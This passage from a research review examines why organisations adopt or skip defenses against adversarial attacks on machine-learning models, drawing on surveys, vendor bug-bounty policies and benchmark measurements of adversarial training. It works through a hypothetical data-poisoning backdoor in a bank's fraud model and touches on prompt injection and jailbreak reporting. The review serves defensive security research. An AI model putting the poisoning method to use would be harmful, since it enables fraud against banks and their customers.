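The median awareness score of 0.389 doesn't show that awareness was low, because 0 and 1 are the scores of the least and most aware people in the sample, as the paper acknowledges. Factor scores average zero by construction, and here they ranged from −1.55 to 2.21, so an average respondent gets 1.55/3.76, or 0.41, however much the 83 respondents know as a group. The score also leaves out adversarial training, because answers about it didn't correlate strongly enough with the rest. The 24% who had heard of none of the attacks and the rare use of the libraries are much better evidence of low awareness.

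### Experience, education and responsibility

The awareness score is more useful for comparing respondents. It rose with years of work in machine learning, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put people in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so experience accounts for only about 13% of the variation in people's ranks.

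The correlation between experience and security knowledge has more than one possible explanation. People may learn about security as they work, or people who like the technical side may both stay in the field longer and read more about attacks. Respondents who built their own models or tools scored higher than those who didn't, which fits either explanation. Following the same people over several years would help separate the two, but each respondent answered only once.

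Awareness did not rise with level of education (p = 0.83), but this does not show that teaching is ineffective. Sixty-eight of the 83 respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate and only two had stopped at secondary school, so there was little variation in education to test. The question also covered the level of the degree, not its content. Only 30% said they had learned about machine learning security at university, while 73.5% named practice and 67.5% named self-study.

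Boenisch and colleagues found no significant difference in knowledge of attacks between practitioners who worked with personal data and those who didn't, even though attacks on personal data could do more harm. Grosse and colleagues expected their 18 healthcare respondents to worry more than others about membership inference, which could expose patients, but found no significant difference (p = 0.7). The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The 15 respondents from IT security companies did worry more than others about membership inference, evasion and backdoors. Samples this small can only hint at an explanation, but concern seems to depend more on being around security people than on having sensitive data.

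When Boenisch and colleagues asked who took care of the security of machine learning models, most respondents named themselves, themselves with colleagues, or a designated expert. Some respondents at companies of all sizes answered "nobody", and the researchers found no significant link between a company's size and who was responsible. Their discussion adds that the people responsible tend to be better educated, but their own test of this was not significant (p = 0.395). These results are more reassuring than the interviews, in which only one participant's organisation had a team for the job.

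The difference may be smaller than it looks. Several respondents added that their IT department looked after the models' security, but an IT department can protect a server well without knowing what an adversarial example is. Others relied on their cloud provider, and one hoped that the provider's "default security support is enough".

About 65% of the respondents said that securing their models was important or very important, but they scored no higher on awareness than the rest (correlation 0.07). This is a common problem with self-report, because people taking a survey about security can easily agree that it matters. The respondent whose remark gives the paper its title had never thought about securing models, and explained that the models were mainly for research and not for production. A model that no outsider will ever use has little need for an adversarial defense.

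### How likely practitioners think an attack is

Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 respondents to estimate the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months. Only 17.2% rated it high or very high, and 49.6% rated it low or very low. About half of the respondents therefore did not expect to need a defense soon, even though the group was unusually interested in the subject.

Before mentioning any particular attack, the researchers asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. Attacks on models came up 21 times, other security problems, such as access control and flaws in open-source software, came up 35 times, and data problems came up 52 times, though many of the data answers were too vague to classify. This matches what the security analyst said in the earlier interviews, where he or she put phishing and malware first.

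The same survey also provides a figure that is easy to misuse. Asked whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, 24 people (17.3%) said yes. Their descriptions were as follows:

| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| An evasion attack | 3 |
| A poisoning attack | 2 |
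| Another security incident, such as hackers using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |

That leaves five attacks on machine learning, or 3.6% of the sample. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers were flooding a system to work out how to do well in it. One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, employees who labeled training data at a partner company delayed or sabotaged the labels because they feared that automation would replace them.

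Only three of the 139 respondents clearly described a deliberate attack on a model. The true number may be higher, because some of the nine unclear answers could have been about attacks and because people can't report attacks they didn't notice. Also, up to 35 of the respondents were academics with no industry experience. Still, the low estimates of risk fit what these practitioners had seen.

Grosse and colleagues have some evidence on whether more knowledge would change those estimates. Respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated each of the attacks as more relevant to their work than other respondents did, but they did not estimate a significantly higher risk of an attack in the next year. If that holds more widely, teaching practitioners about the attacks would persuade more of them that the attacks are relevant to their work, but perhaps not that they need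 a defense now.

### Which organisations take more measures

Grosse and colleagues also looked for characteristics of organisations that take more security measures. They used ordinal regression, which estimates how each factor relates to an outcome with ordered levels while holding the other factors constant. The outcome was how many "mitigations", from zero to seven, a respondent's organisation had for its AI systems.

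| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumventions experienced | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Estimated risk of an attack | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.013 |
| AI maturity (how far projects have got, up to more than five years in production) | 0.15 | 0.045 to 0.246 | 0.004 |
| Number of employees | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 | 0.87 |

A positive coefficient means organisations higher on that factor tended to have more mitigations. The coefficients aren't comparable with each other because the factors have different scales. A p-value is the probability that a relationship at least this strong would turn up by chance if none existed.

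Organisations that have had trouble, expect trouble or have deployed models take more measures, and size alone makes no difference. On its face, this supports the view that organisations act sensibly. If ignorance were the whole explanation, the number of measures they take would have little to do with their risk.

The seven mitigations were documentation, guidelines, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response, security testing and an item called "mitigations". Only the last could refer directly to adversarial defenses, although security testing might include tests with adversarial examples. An organisation could therefore score four without any adversarial defense, while an organisation that had done only adversarial training would score one. The regression shows which organisations are careful about AI in general, but neither it nor any other result in the survey shows which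 of them adopt adversarial defenses.

The direction of cause is uncertain too. An attack may prompt an organisation to write an incident plan, but an organisation with a plan is also more likely to notice and record an attack. Estimated risk has the same problem, because writing the documentation could make people think about threats. Maturity is easier to interpret, since a team still evaluating uses for AI has no model in service to protect. That may be a sensible reason to wait, although adversarial training and data checks are easier to include from the start than to add later.

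Respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning reported an average of 3.45 measures, against 2.72 for those who had not. The paper's text gives p = 0.0024, but the table in its appendix gives 0.05, which is borderline. The courses may not explain the difference, since a company that takes security seriously may both adopt more measures and send its staff on courses. The survey also relied on one person's answer to represent a whole organisation.

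### Why respondents called an attack irrelevant

This survey's free-text answers are its most useful part for judging whether non-adoption is reasonable. Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences without naming it, then asked respondents how relevant it was to their work and why. As a check, they included an invented attack in which training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it far less relevant than the real attacks, so most of them were evidently reading the descriptions.

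Three reasons for calling an attack irrelevant came up for all four attacks. The table shows how many answers gave each reason.

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can't reach the data or the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack doesn't apply to this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Nobody would be motivated to do it | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

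Whether lack of access is a good reason to go without defenses depends on the attack. For poisoning, a typical answer was that no one could get at the training samples. One respondent's company trained on data from clinical studies that it ran itself, which is a strong reason to doubt that outsiders could poison the data. But data that is secure today may have come from a source that an attacker could tamper with.

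The later survey of 271 people shows how often this happens. Nearly 72% said third parties had no access to their training data. Of those, 47% used no data from public sources such as the internet, so their answer is fairly credible. At least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 17% took more than half. An attacker could tamper with that data before the company collected it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how easily such tampering would get past the companies' quality checks.

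A backdoor can also come from a model that someone else trained. Almost half of the 271 adapted such a model, and only 24% said they used none. Restricting access to the company's data won't remove a backdoor that is already in the original model, and the workers who sabotaged labels in the earlier survey had access because labelling was their job.

Claims that an attacker had no access were weaker still for evasion, and some respondents made the same mistake as the interviewees. Five dismissed the attack by describing their training data. Another listed multifactor login, role-based access, logging and encryption, none of which would stop a customer. The question's wording may partly explain these answers, because it described the attack as "altering test data", which sounds like editing a stored file. Someone who worked with podcasts argued that an attacker would have to corrupt many copies,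 because several distributors stored the audio. But a podcast's producer could alter the recording before uploading it, and every distributor would then store the altered version.

In the later survey, 39.5% said third parties could query their model and 48.1% said they could not. So for roughly half of these models, lack of access is a good reason to give evasion by outsiders a low priority. Query limits also help, since black-box methods often need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Around 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 in total, which would block many such attacks, while about 24% allowed at least 1,000, enough to try a typical black-box method. Some companies may have set their limits simply to save money.

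These figures probably understate the exposure. The researchers grouped a company's clients with its employees and used "third party" to mean anyone, and respondents could answer that access was "under access control". A bank that lets customers query a credit model might well choose that answer, even though a customer could be the attacker. The respondents were also self-selected and described their own systems, and about a fifth skipped the question about the number of queries. The paper reports a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample.

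Access was also not significantly related to how long a respondent had worked in security or AI security. This suggests that companies restrict who can query a model for business reasons, not to keep attackers out. If so, many models that outsiders can't query are safe largely by accident, and will stop being safe when a company decides to sell access.

Having no public interface to the model is a sound reason not to defend against model stealing, at least by outsiders. One respondent argued that the model would run on customers' devices, where an attacker would have it anyway. That makes copying it through queries pointless, but it makes evasion easier, because the attacker can calculate the best change to the input directly.

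The most common reason overall was that it was **not relevant to this use**. Several people said that their training data was public or not sensitive, which is a good reason to ignore membership inference because the attack would reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't look up. A respondent in the news business gave a worse reason, that their models learned from old data and worked on new data, so a match was unlikely. But the attacker can choose to test an old record.

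Others thought that stealing their model would be useless because outsiders lacked the expertise to interpret it, but the most likely thief is a competitor, who would have that expertise. Three people said that they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be worthless. That is reasonable if the concern is a rival product, but a thief who only wants to practice an evasion attack on the copy may need it for just a few hours.

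The lack of a motivated attacker is the hardest reason to check, because nobody can survey the people who might attack. It can be a good reason, but people who give it may be picturing the wrong attacker. The two clearest cases in this survey involved job seekers and data labellers, who didn't need to be hackers or know anything about machine learning research. Another respondent had watched users test which comments set off the company's spam and abuse filters and then share what they had learned. All these people had ordinary motives that a company could have guessed by asking who would like the model to give a different answer.

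We can't estimate from the free-text answers what share of practitioners have good reasons, because only 40 to 51 people per attack explained why they thought it irrelevant, and most wrote a sentence or less. The answers do show that many practitioners thought about their own system before dismissing an attack, including some who misunderstood the attack. They also show that the same reason can be right for one attack and wrong for another, so a practitioner who rejects every attack for the same reason is probably wrong about at least one.

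The three larger surveys date from 2023 or earlier and focus on models that organisations train or adapt themselves. The survey of 271 excluded people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The answers therefore provide almost no evidence about whether practitioners take prompt injection seriously or use guardrails.

### Accuracy, time and money

Those surveys included few questions about what a defense would cost. Kakkad and colleagues did ask about cost, but only 12 people answered. They recruited respondents through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni, and paid each $5 for a ten-minute survey. All the respondents worked in machine learning or security.

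When asked what adding security to a machine learning project would affect, 68% of the 12 respondents said the model's accuracy, 16% said time and 16% said performance, which presumably means eight, two and two people. They also rated how important various factors were when considering security. Ethics came first, then convenience, then money, though some people did rate money as important.

The researchers wanted to know why companies don't adopt security measures, but they asked respondents for their own opinions. Someone can sincerely rate ethics above money and still work for a company that won't pay for a defense. In the interviews, people talked about real projects and repeatedly mentioned deadlines and cost. The low rating for money may only mean that people don't like to say it matters more than ethics.

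The paper also reports that people with an education in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on models, with a value of 0.035 from Fisher's exact test, a method for small tables of counts. But 0.035 is the probability of the observed table alone. The test also adds the probabilities of all other tables that are at least as unlikely, which raises the result to about 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

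The worry about accuracy is the most believable of these results, because several interviewees raised it too. But Kakkad and colleagues did not ask how much accuracy people expected to lose or would accept losing. A bank might accept a fraud model that was half a percentage point less accurate but refuse one that was ten points less accurate.

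## Organisation surveys and policies: who is responsible and who pays

Executives and heads of security decide whether a bank will pay for security and how much accuracy it will give up for it. A data scientist rarely makes these decisions alone. Several recent surveys of these leaders cover AI, but most of the questions don't distinguish between checking an AI product that the organisation buys and defending a model that it builds.

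### Checking AI tools before deployment

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation has a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition.

The World Economic Forum charts both years' answers under the same question, but the 64% combines the 40% who review their tools periodically with the 24% who assess them only once. If the 2025 questionnaire offered a plain yes or no, some people with a one-off check may have answered no. If all of them did, the real rise would be only three percentage points, but that is unlikely because a single assessment before deployment fits the wording of the question. The respondents were also not a random sample. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that they were 804 senior executives, academics, and civil society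 and public-sector leaders from 92 countries.

A yes to this question is weak evidence that an organisation uses adversarial defenses. Suppose a bank wants to rent an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers. Its security team might ask the supplier where it stores the emails, who can read them and which security certificates it holds. The bank could then truthfully answer yes, even if nobody had tried prompt injection on the assistant. If the bank trains its own fraud-detection model, it has no supplier to ask, so its own staff have to attack the model and change the training if the attack works.

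The 36% who said no are more informative, because an organisation that doesn't assess its AI tools at all has almost certainly not tested them against adversarial attacks.

### British businesses without AI-specific practices

For its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked businesses whether they had security practices specifically for AI. Interviewers telephoned 10,924 businesses and interviewed the person responsible for cyber security at 350 that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 already using AI, 40% had such practices, 47% had none and 13% were unsure.

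Of the 350 businesses, 90% had at least one arrangement for managing cyber risk, such as a formal policy or a board member in charge, so general carelessness doesn't explain the 47%. The 40% may overstate how many were defending AI systems. Among businesses with current or planned practices, 29% didn't know what these were, 27% mentioned firewalls for AI and 19% said they made sure not to share personal data with third parties. A "firewall for AI" could be a guardrail or an ordinary network firewall, and none of the other answers is clearly an adversarial defense.

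DSIT also asked businesses why they had no AI-specific practices and didn't intend to have any:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Had not considered it, or did not know enough | 14% |
| Do not use AI for anything sensitive | 14% |
| AI is not widely used enough to need specific measures | 11% |
| General security practices already cover it | 10% |

Only the first reason is ignorance. The next two are judgments about risk, and for many of these firms they were probably right. The most common product was ChatGPT, and a firm that uses it to write advertisements has no model of its own to protect. The last reason is sound for passwords but not for attacks that work through a model's ordinary inputs. About half of the group gave none of these four reasons, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap is due to ignorance.

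Of the businesses that paid someone to develop their AI, 63% had specific practices, compared with 31% of those that bought it off the shelf, though only 35 businesses were in the first group. Businesses that built their own AI were about as likely as average to have such practices, which is a little worrying because these businesses control the training. But only about a fifth of the 94 businesses using machine learning had developed it in-house, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

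DSIT warns that the sample does not represent British business as a whole. The newer *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by DSIT and the Home Office, aims to be representative and covers 2,112 businesses. In that survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of this 31%, 24% had practices to manage the risks of using AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to do so.

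The two surveys' figures, 40% and 24%, aren't directly comparable because the second includes businesses that don't use AI yet. Counting the 111 businesses that were only planning to use AI in 2024 as having no practices lowers that year's figure from 40% to about 27%. The samples still differ too much to measure a trend, but they give no sign of the near-doubling that the World Economic Forum reports among its leaders.

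### Buyers who do not ask

Businesses that buy AI might reasonably leave its security to the supplier, provided they ask for it. In the 2024 survey, 39% of the businesses didn't expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and another 33% were unsure. Only 2% mentioned protection against hacking. In the newer survey, 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. One medium-sized business said in an interview that it had adopted customer-management software without multi-factor login, even though the respondent had raised the problem beforehand.

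Companies that sell protection report something similar. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 providers of AI security. Providers who saw little interest from clients mostly said that clients didn't see security as a priority, underestimated the chance or impact of a breach, or thought their existing measures were enough. Only a few providers answered this question, and sellers have a commercial reason to believe that customers underestimate the danger. On average, the 50 providers rated client interest between 6.2 and 7.2 out of 10, though 70% said that more demand from clients would help them expand what they offer.

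Client demand can prompt firms to act quickly on security. A small firm in the breaches survey was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, "purely because clients are asking for it". But the certificate covers firewalls, secure configuration, access controls, malware protection and software updates, so a company could meet all five requirements and still use a model that is easily fooled.

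### Which department is in charge, and whose budget pays

The available figures on who is responsible for AI security come from a survey by Acuvity, a company that sells AI security products. Security Magazine reports that the chief information officer, who runs IT, led AI security at 29% of organisations, followed by the chief data officer at 17% and infrastructure teams at 15%. The chief information security officer (CISO), who heads the security team and usually leads other kinds of security, came fourth at 14.5%.

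Acuvity benefits if companies think their AI is badly governed, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They also don't necessarily indicate a problem, since a chief data officer can order checks on training data, which a CISO often can't. But it is the CISO's staff who know how attackers behave, and they may assume that whoever leads on AI is handling AI security.

Evidence on budgets is thinner. The research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed CISOs in April and May 2026. IT Brief Australia reports that among those optimistic about managing AI risk, 81% controlled the AI security budget and 74% said ownership of AI governance was clearly defined. If control of the budget goes together with optimism, as the survey found, the share for all CISOs must be lower than 81%. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* gives the sample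 size as 113 and notes that these are associations, so the budget may not be what makes a CISO confident. The survey also measured confidence, which a CISO can have in a model that nobody has tested.

The same caution applies to *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey Google commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, a professional body. It names governance as the strongest predictor of "AI readiness" and links mature programmes to higher confidence and more staff training, but neither confidence nor training measures how well a model withstands an attack.

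Spending seems to be rising. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which carries the name of the security vendor Netskope, 90% of respondents planned to invest more in AI-specific security controls over the next year. ETR (2026), a market research firm, says in a press release that protection for generative AI has overtaken cloud security as the top budget priority among 517 security leaders. Neither figure shows how much these organisations spend, and any increases may be small. Much of the money may go towards stopping staff from leaking data through chatbots, which was the leading concern about generative AI in the World Economic Forum's survey.

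In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that organisational capacity, integration and cost can prevent adoption even where a fix exists. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security. For some attacks, it is also hard to say who should do the work of defending against them.

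### A backdoor that passes through every team

Suppose the bank that trains its own fraud model adds two million payments from a pool of data shared between banks. Criminals with accounts at another bank in the pool have made 400 payments of exactly 41.17 to a shop they control. The criminals made the payments look like typical card theft, at night and from a foreign country, but never reported them as fraud. The pool therefore labels them genuine, and the model learns that a payment of 41.17 to this shop is safe whatever else looks wrong.

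The data engineers receive the file and check that the supplier is approved, no fields are missing and no payment appears twice. The 400 payments really happened, so they pass every check, and they make up only 0.02% of the file. The engineers don't decide what counts as fraud or know which patterns the model will learn. They can reasonably think that judging the labels is a job for the people who train the model on them.

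The data scientists have the best chance of catching the backdoor. They could look for small groups of payments that resemble fraud but are all labelled "genuine". However, the data engineers have already approved the file, and the accuracy test shows no problem. If the team holds back a tenth of the data for testing, it will include about 40 of the planted payments. Calling these genuine counts as correct, so the backdoor slightly raises the model's score. The data scientists also see data tampering as a security matter, and therefore a job for the bank's security team.

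**The security team** watches the live system. When the criminals use 1,000 stolen cards to make one payment each, the team sees 1,000 valid requests through the normal channel. No one has broken in, and the software has worked as designed. Any wrongly approved payments look like a problem with the model's accuracy, which is the data scientists' responsibility.

A fourth group, the fraud investigators, learns of the loss of 41,170 as customers complain over the following weeks. Every fraud model misses some thefts, so the investigators refund the customers and label the payments as fraud. Next month's retraining might then remove the backdoor without anyone knowing it existed.

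Each team in this case has checked what it normally answers for, so none has been lazy. But an extra check for suspicious groups would take up the data scientists' time, while the savings would go to the fraud department. Making the CISO or the chief data officer responsible for "AI security" would help only if that person could ask for the extra check and pay for the data scientists' time.

Contracts can make such a boundary official. One large business in the breaches survey houses its clients' computers, and when describing what the clients run on them, it said "it's not our business". If the bank rented its fraud model, the supplier would collect the data and train the model, and the bank would see only the approvals. An investigator who noticed the odd payments of 41.17 would need someone at the supplier to report them to.

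### Vendors' policies on reporting attacks

Many software companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders can report security flaws and which flaws the company wants to hear about. Some also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. These documents are useful evidence because they don't depend on one employee's survey answer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors taken from the market analyst Gartner's product lists.

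The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy without payment, and the remaining 8% or so offered little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded the main kinds of AI vulnerability.

| Reported problem | Accepted | Excluded |
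|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model stealing | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Inference attacks, which extract information about training data | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that adversarial examples are in scope 80% of the time, but this is four out of five mentions, or 1.5% of the 264 vendors. Most vendors don't mention these attacks, so they neither accept nor exclude them.

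A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them, though. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Only seven vendors rejected reports of AI vulnerabilities outright, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called the exclusion temporary.

The vendors that exclude particular attacks often give reasons, and some of those reasons are good. Google argues that jailbreaking affects only the user's own session, so only the attacker sees the result. That argument wouldn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the victim is someone else. GitHub deliberately leaves certain low risks undefended as a trade-off between security and usability.

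OpenAI gives a different reason. It says that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. An engineer can often correct a faulty line of code in a day, but changing what a model has learned may mean retraining it. This is a fair reason to leave such problems out of a bounty, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. OpenAI is one of eight vendors that take AI reports through a separate channel without paying for them. Piao and colleagues suggest, though they didn't check, that ordinary bug reports may go to software engineers and AI reports to data scientists. The vendor's teams would then be divided in the same way as the bank's.

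Responsibility can also be unclear between companies. Many AI applications run on another company's model, so a customer who finds an attack may not know whether to tell the application's maker or the model's. Of the model providers, 48% mention AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, which other companies use to build models, 68% have no reporting channel of any kind. Piao and colleagues think these platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the missing channels less serious.

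A policy shows which reports a vendor invites, but a vendor that invites none may still test its models privately or run guardrails. Even so, the dates suggest that vendors were slow to respond. Researchers published the first model-stealing attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft, the first vendors in the sample to say they wanted reports of it, did so in 2023.

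## Measurements: what defenses cost in accuracy, computation and delay

Practitioners often say that an adversarial defense would make their model less accurate or take time they don't have, but hardly any of the interviewees had tried one. Researchers have built and tested hundreds of defended models, nearly all image classifiers. Their measurements support the worry about accuracy much more strongly than the one about computing.

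### How much longer adversarial training takes

In ordinary training, the program works through the data in batches. For each batch, it runs the model forward to get the loss, then works backward to find how each parameter affected the loss, and adjusts the parameters. Each attack step in adversarial training takes another forward and backward pass. With *k* attack steps per batch, the program makes *k* such pairs of passes before the pair that trains the model:

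$$\frac{\text{cost of adversarial training}}{\text{cost of ordinary training}}\approx k+1$$

Training with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used ten steps for three common methods, which by the same rule takes about 11 times as much. The rule gives a slightly high figure if the program calculates gradients only for the inputs during the attack and skips those for the parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) list the relative computation for one, two and three steps as 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. These ratios match the rule exactly, though they may have calculated the figures instead of timing them. They also cite an earlier estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

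Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) give a much higher figure in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Citing Madry and colleagues, they write that making a model robust can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Under the *k* + 1 rule, that would require 99 to over 999 attack steps per batch, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues compare used at most three.

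A team could reach Raff and colleagues' range by enlarging its model and dataset while adding the defense. Wang and colleagues' largest model has a billion parameters and took about 12 times the computation of the previous best robust model. That earlier model used three attack steps, so it had already taken about four times the computation of an undefended model of its size. The billion-parameter model therefore took about 48 times as much computation as that undefended model. Wang and colleagues estimate that without their shortcuts they would have needed about 250 times the computation of the earlier model, or about 1,000 times that of the undefended one. But most of that computation comes from the bigger model and the extra data, which would increase the computation for an undefended model too. A team that keeps its own model and data should expect training to take roughly three to 11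 times its usual computation, plus some trial runs to find good settings.

Whether that is a problem depends on how much money and time ordinary training takes. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at $40 to $100,000. Eight times that is $320 to $800,000. Many models that work on tables of records would be near the bottom of the range. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy trained neural networks to detect intrusions in network traffic records, which took 7 to 37 seconds each. Eleven times 37 seconds is under seven minutes, and even 1,000 times is about ten hours.

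The cost of computing is therefore a poor reason for the bank to reject adversarial training for a small fraud model, even if it retrains the model every month. Staff may cost far more. The interviewee who thought a proper defense would cost millions of dollars a year was counting specialists' salaries.

### Cheaper versions and their weaknesses

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the extra passes. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the inputs and the parameters. "Fast" adversarial training takes only one attack step per batch, which reduces computation to about twice that of ordinary training.

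RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how much robustness is lost in exchange for these savings. It tests published defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. Madry and colleagues' model from 2018 has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. A "free" model with the same architecture has 86.11% and 41.47%. Losing about one point of clean accuracy and two and a half of robust accuracy would be a reasonable trade for many teams.

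One-step training can also fail completely. In what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, the model learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but not a more careful one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. At the three smaller attack sizes, one-step training's robust accuracy was only about a point lower. At the largest, it was 0%, while ten-step training kept 4.13% and an improved one-step method kept 3.46%. A team that tested its model only with the attack used in training could miss this failure.

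Training for longer doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate was first reduced, then fell as training continued. A team therefore has to test the model against attacks at intervals during training and keep the best version, which takes a little more computation and someone who knows to do it.

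Wang and colleagues reduced computation with a smaller loss of accuracy. They did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack. Shrinking the images cut computation by 75% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps in the long first stage would have doubled that stage's computation without making the model more robust.

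### Why robustness can lower accuracy

A simplified fraud model shows how the two kinds of accuracy can conflict. Suppose the card's past transactions point to the right answer 90% of the time, and the thief can't change them. The model also sees 100 weak signals about the payment, such as its timing and the type of shop, which the thief can change. Each weak signal is a random number with standard deviation 1 and an average of +0.3 for genuine payments and −0.3 for fraud. Any one of them has the right sign only 62% of the time. But if the signals are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it has the right sign with probability

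$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%$$

A model that uses this average is almost perfect on ordinary payments. A thief who shifts every weak signal by 0.6 moves the average for his payment from −0.3 to +0.3, and the model then catches him about 0.1% of the time. Each shift is smaller than one standard deviation, so none would look odd on its own. A model that uses only the card's history is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. It gains nearly 90 points of robust accuracy and loses ten points of clean accuracy. More training data wouldn't remove the conflict, because the weak signals are both informative and easy to fake.

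Raff and colleagues likewise attribute the loss to robust models giving up weak signals that are useful but that an attacker can exploit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues (2019) with a theoretical analysis showing that the conflict is inherent and not simply the result of poor training methods.

When Wang and colleagues raised the number of attack steps in the final training stage of a single design from one to three, robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

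The conflict probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall on images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports a small study in which people classified about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attack had changed most of the remaining 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted. No robust model comes close to 90%, so the attacked images must contain a lot of information that today's models don't use.

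### Accuracy on the image benchmarks

The table compares some of the best robust models with undefended ones. ImageNet is a larger benchmark, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Its usual robustness test allows an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Benchmark and model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended model on the leaderboard | 94.78% | 0% |
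| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, median undefended model | 82.60% | Below 10% for nearly all |
| ImageNet, most robust model on the leaderboard | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' largest model | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are from RobustBench as of April 2026. Bunzel reports the figures for RobustBench's top ImageNet model and the undefended median. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives the figure of below 10% as a general finding about undefended image classifiers. Wang and colleagues measured their own model.

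On CIFAR-10, the best robust model misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images, about 13 times as many as the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, which misclassifies 0.5%. The accuracy gap on the leaderboard is only 1.1 percentage points, but the undefended model there is a fairly small, old design, while the robust one is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images.

Bunzel's study addresses this problem directly. He took 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench and subtracted the clean accuracy of various undefended models. The comparison closest to a practitioner's decision is with an undefended model of exactly the same architecture:

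| Benchmark and limit on the attack | Models with an exact match | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small limit on the overall change to the image | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 10 | 14.0 points |

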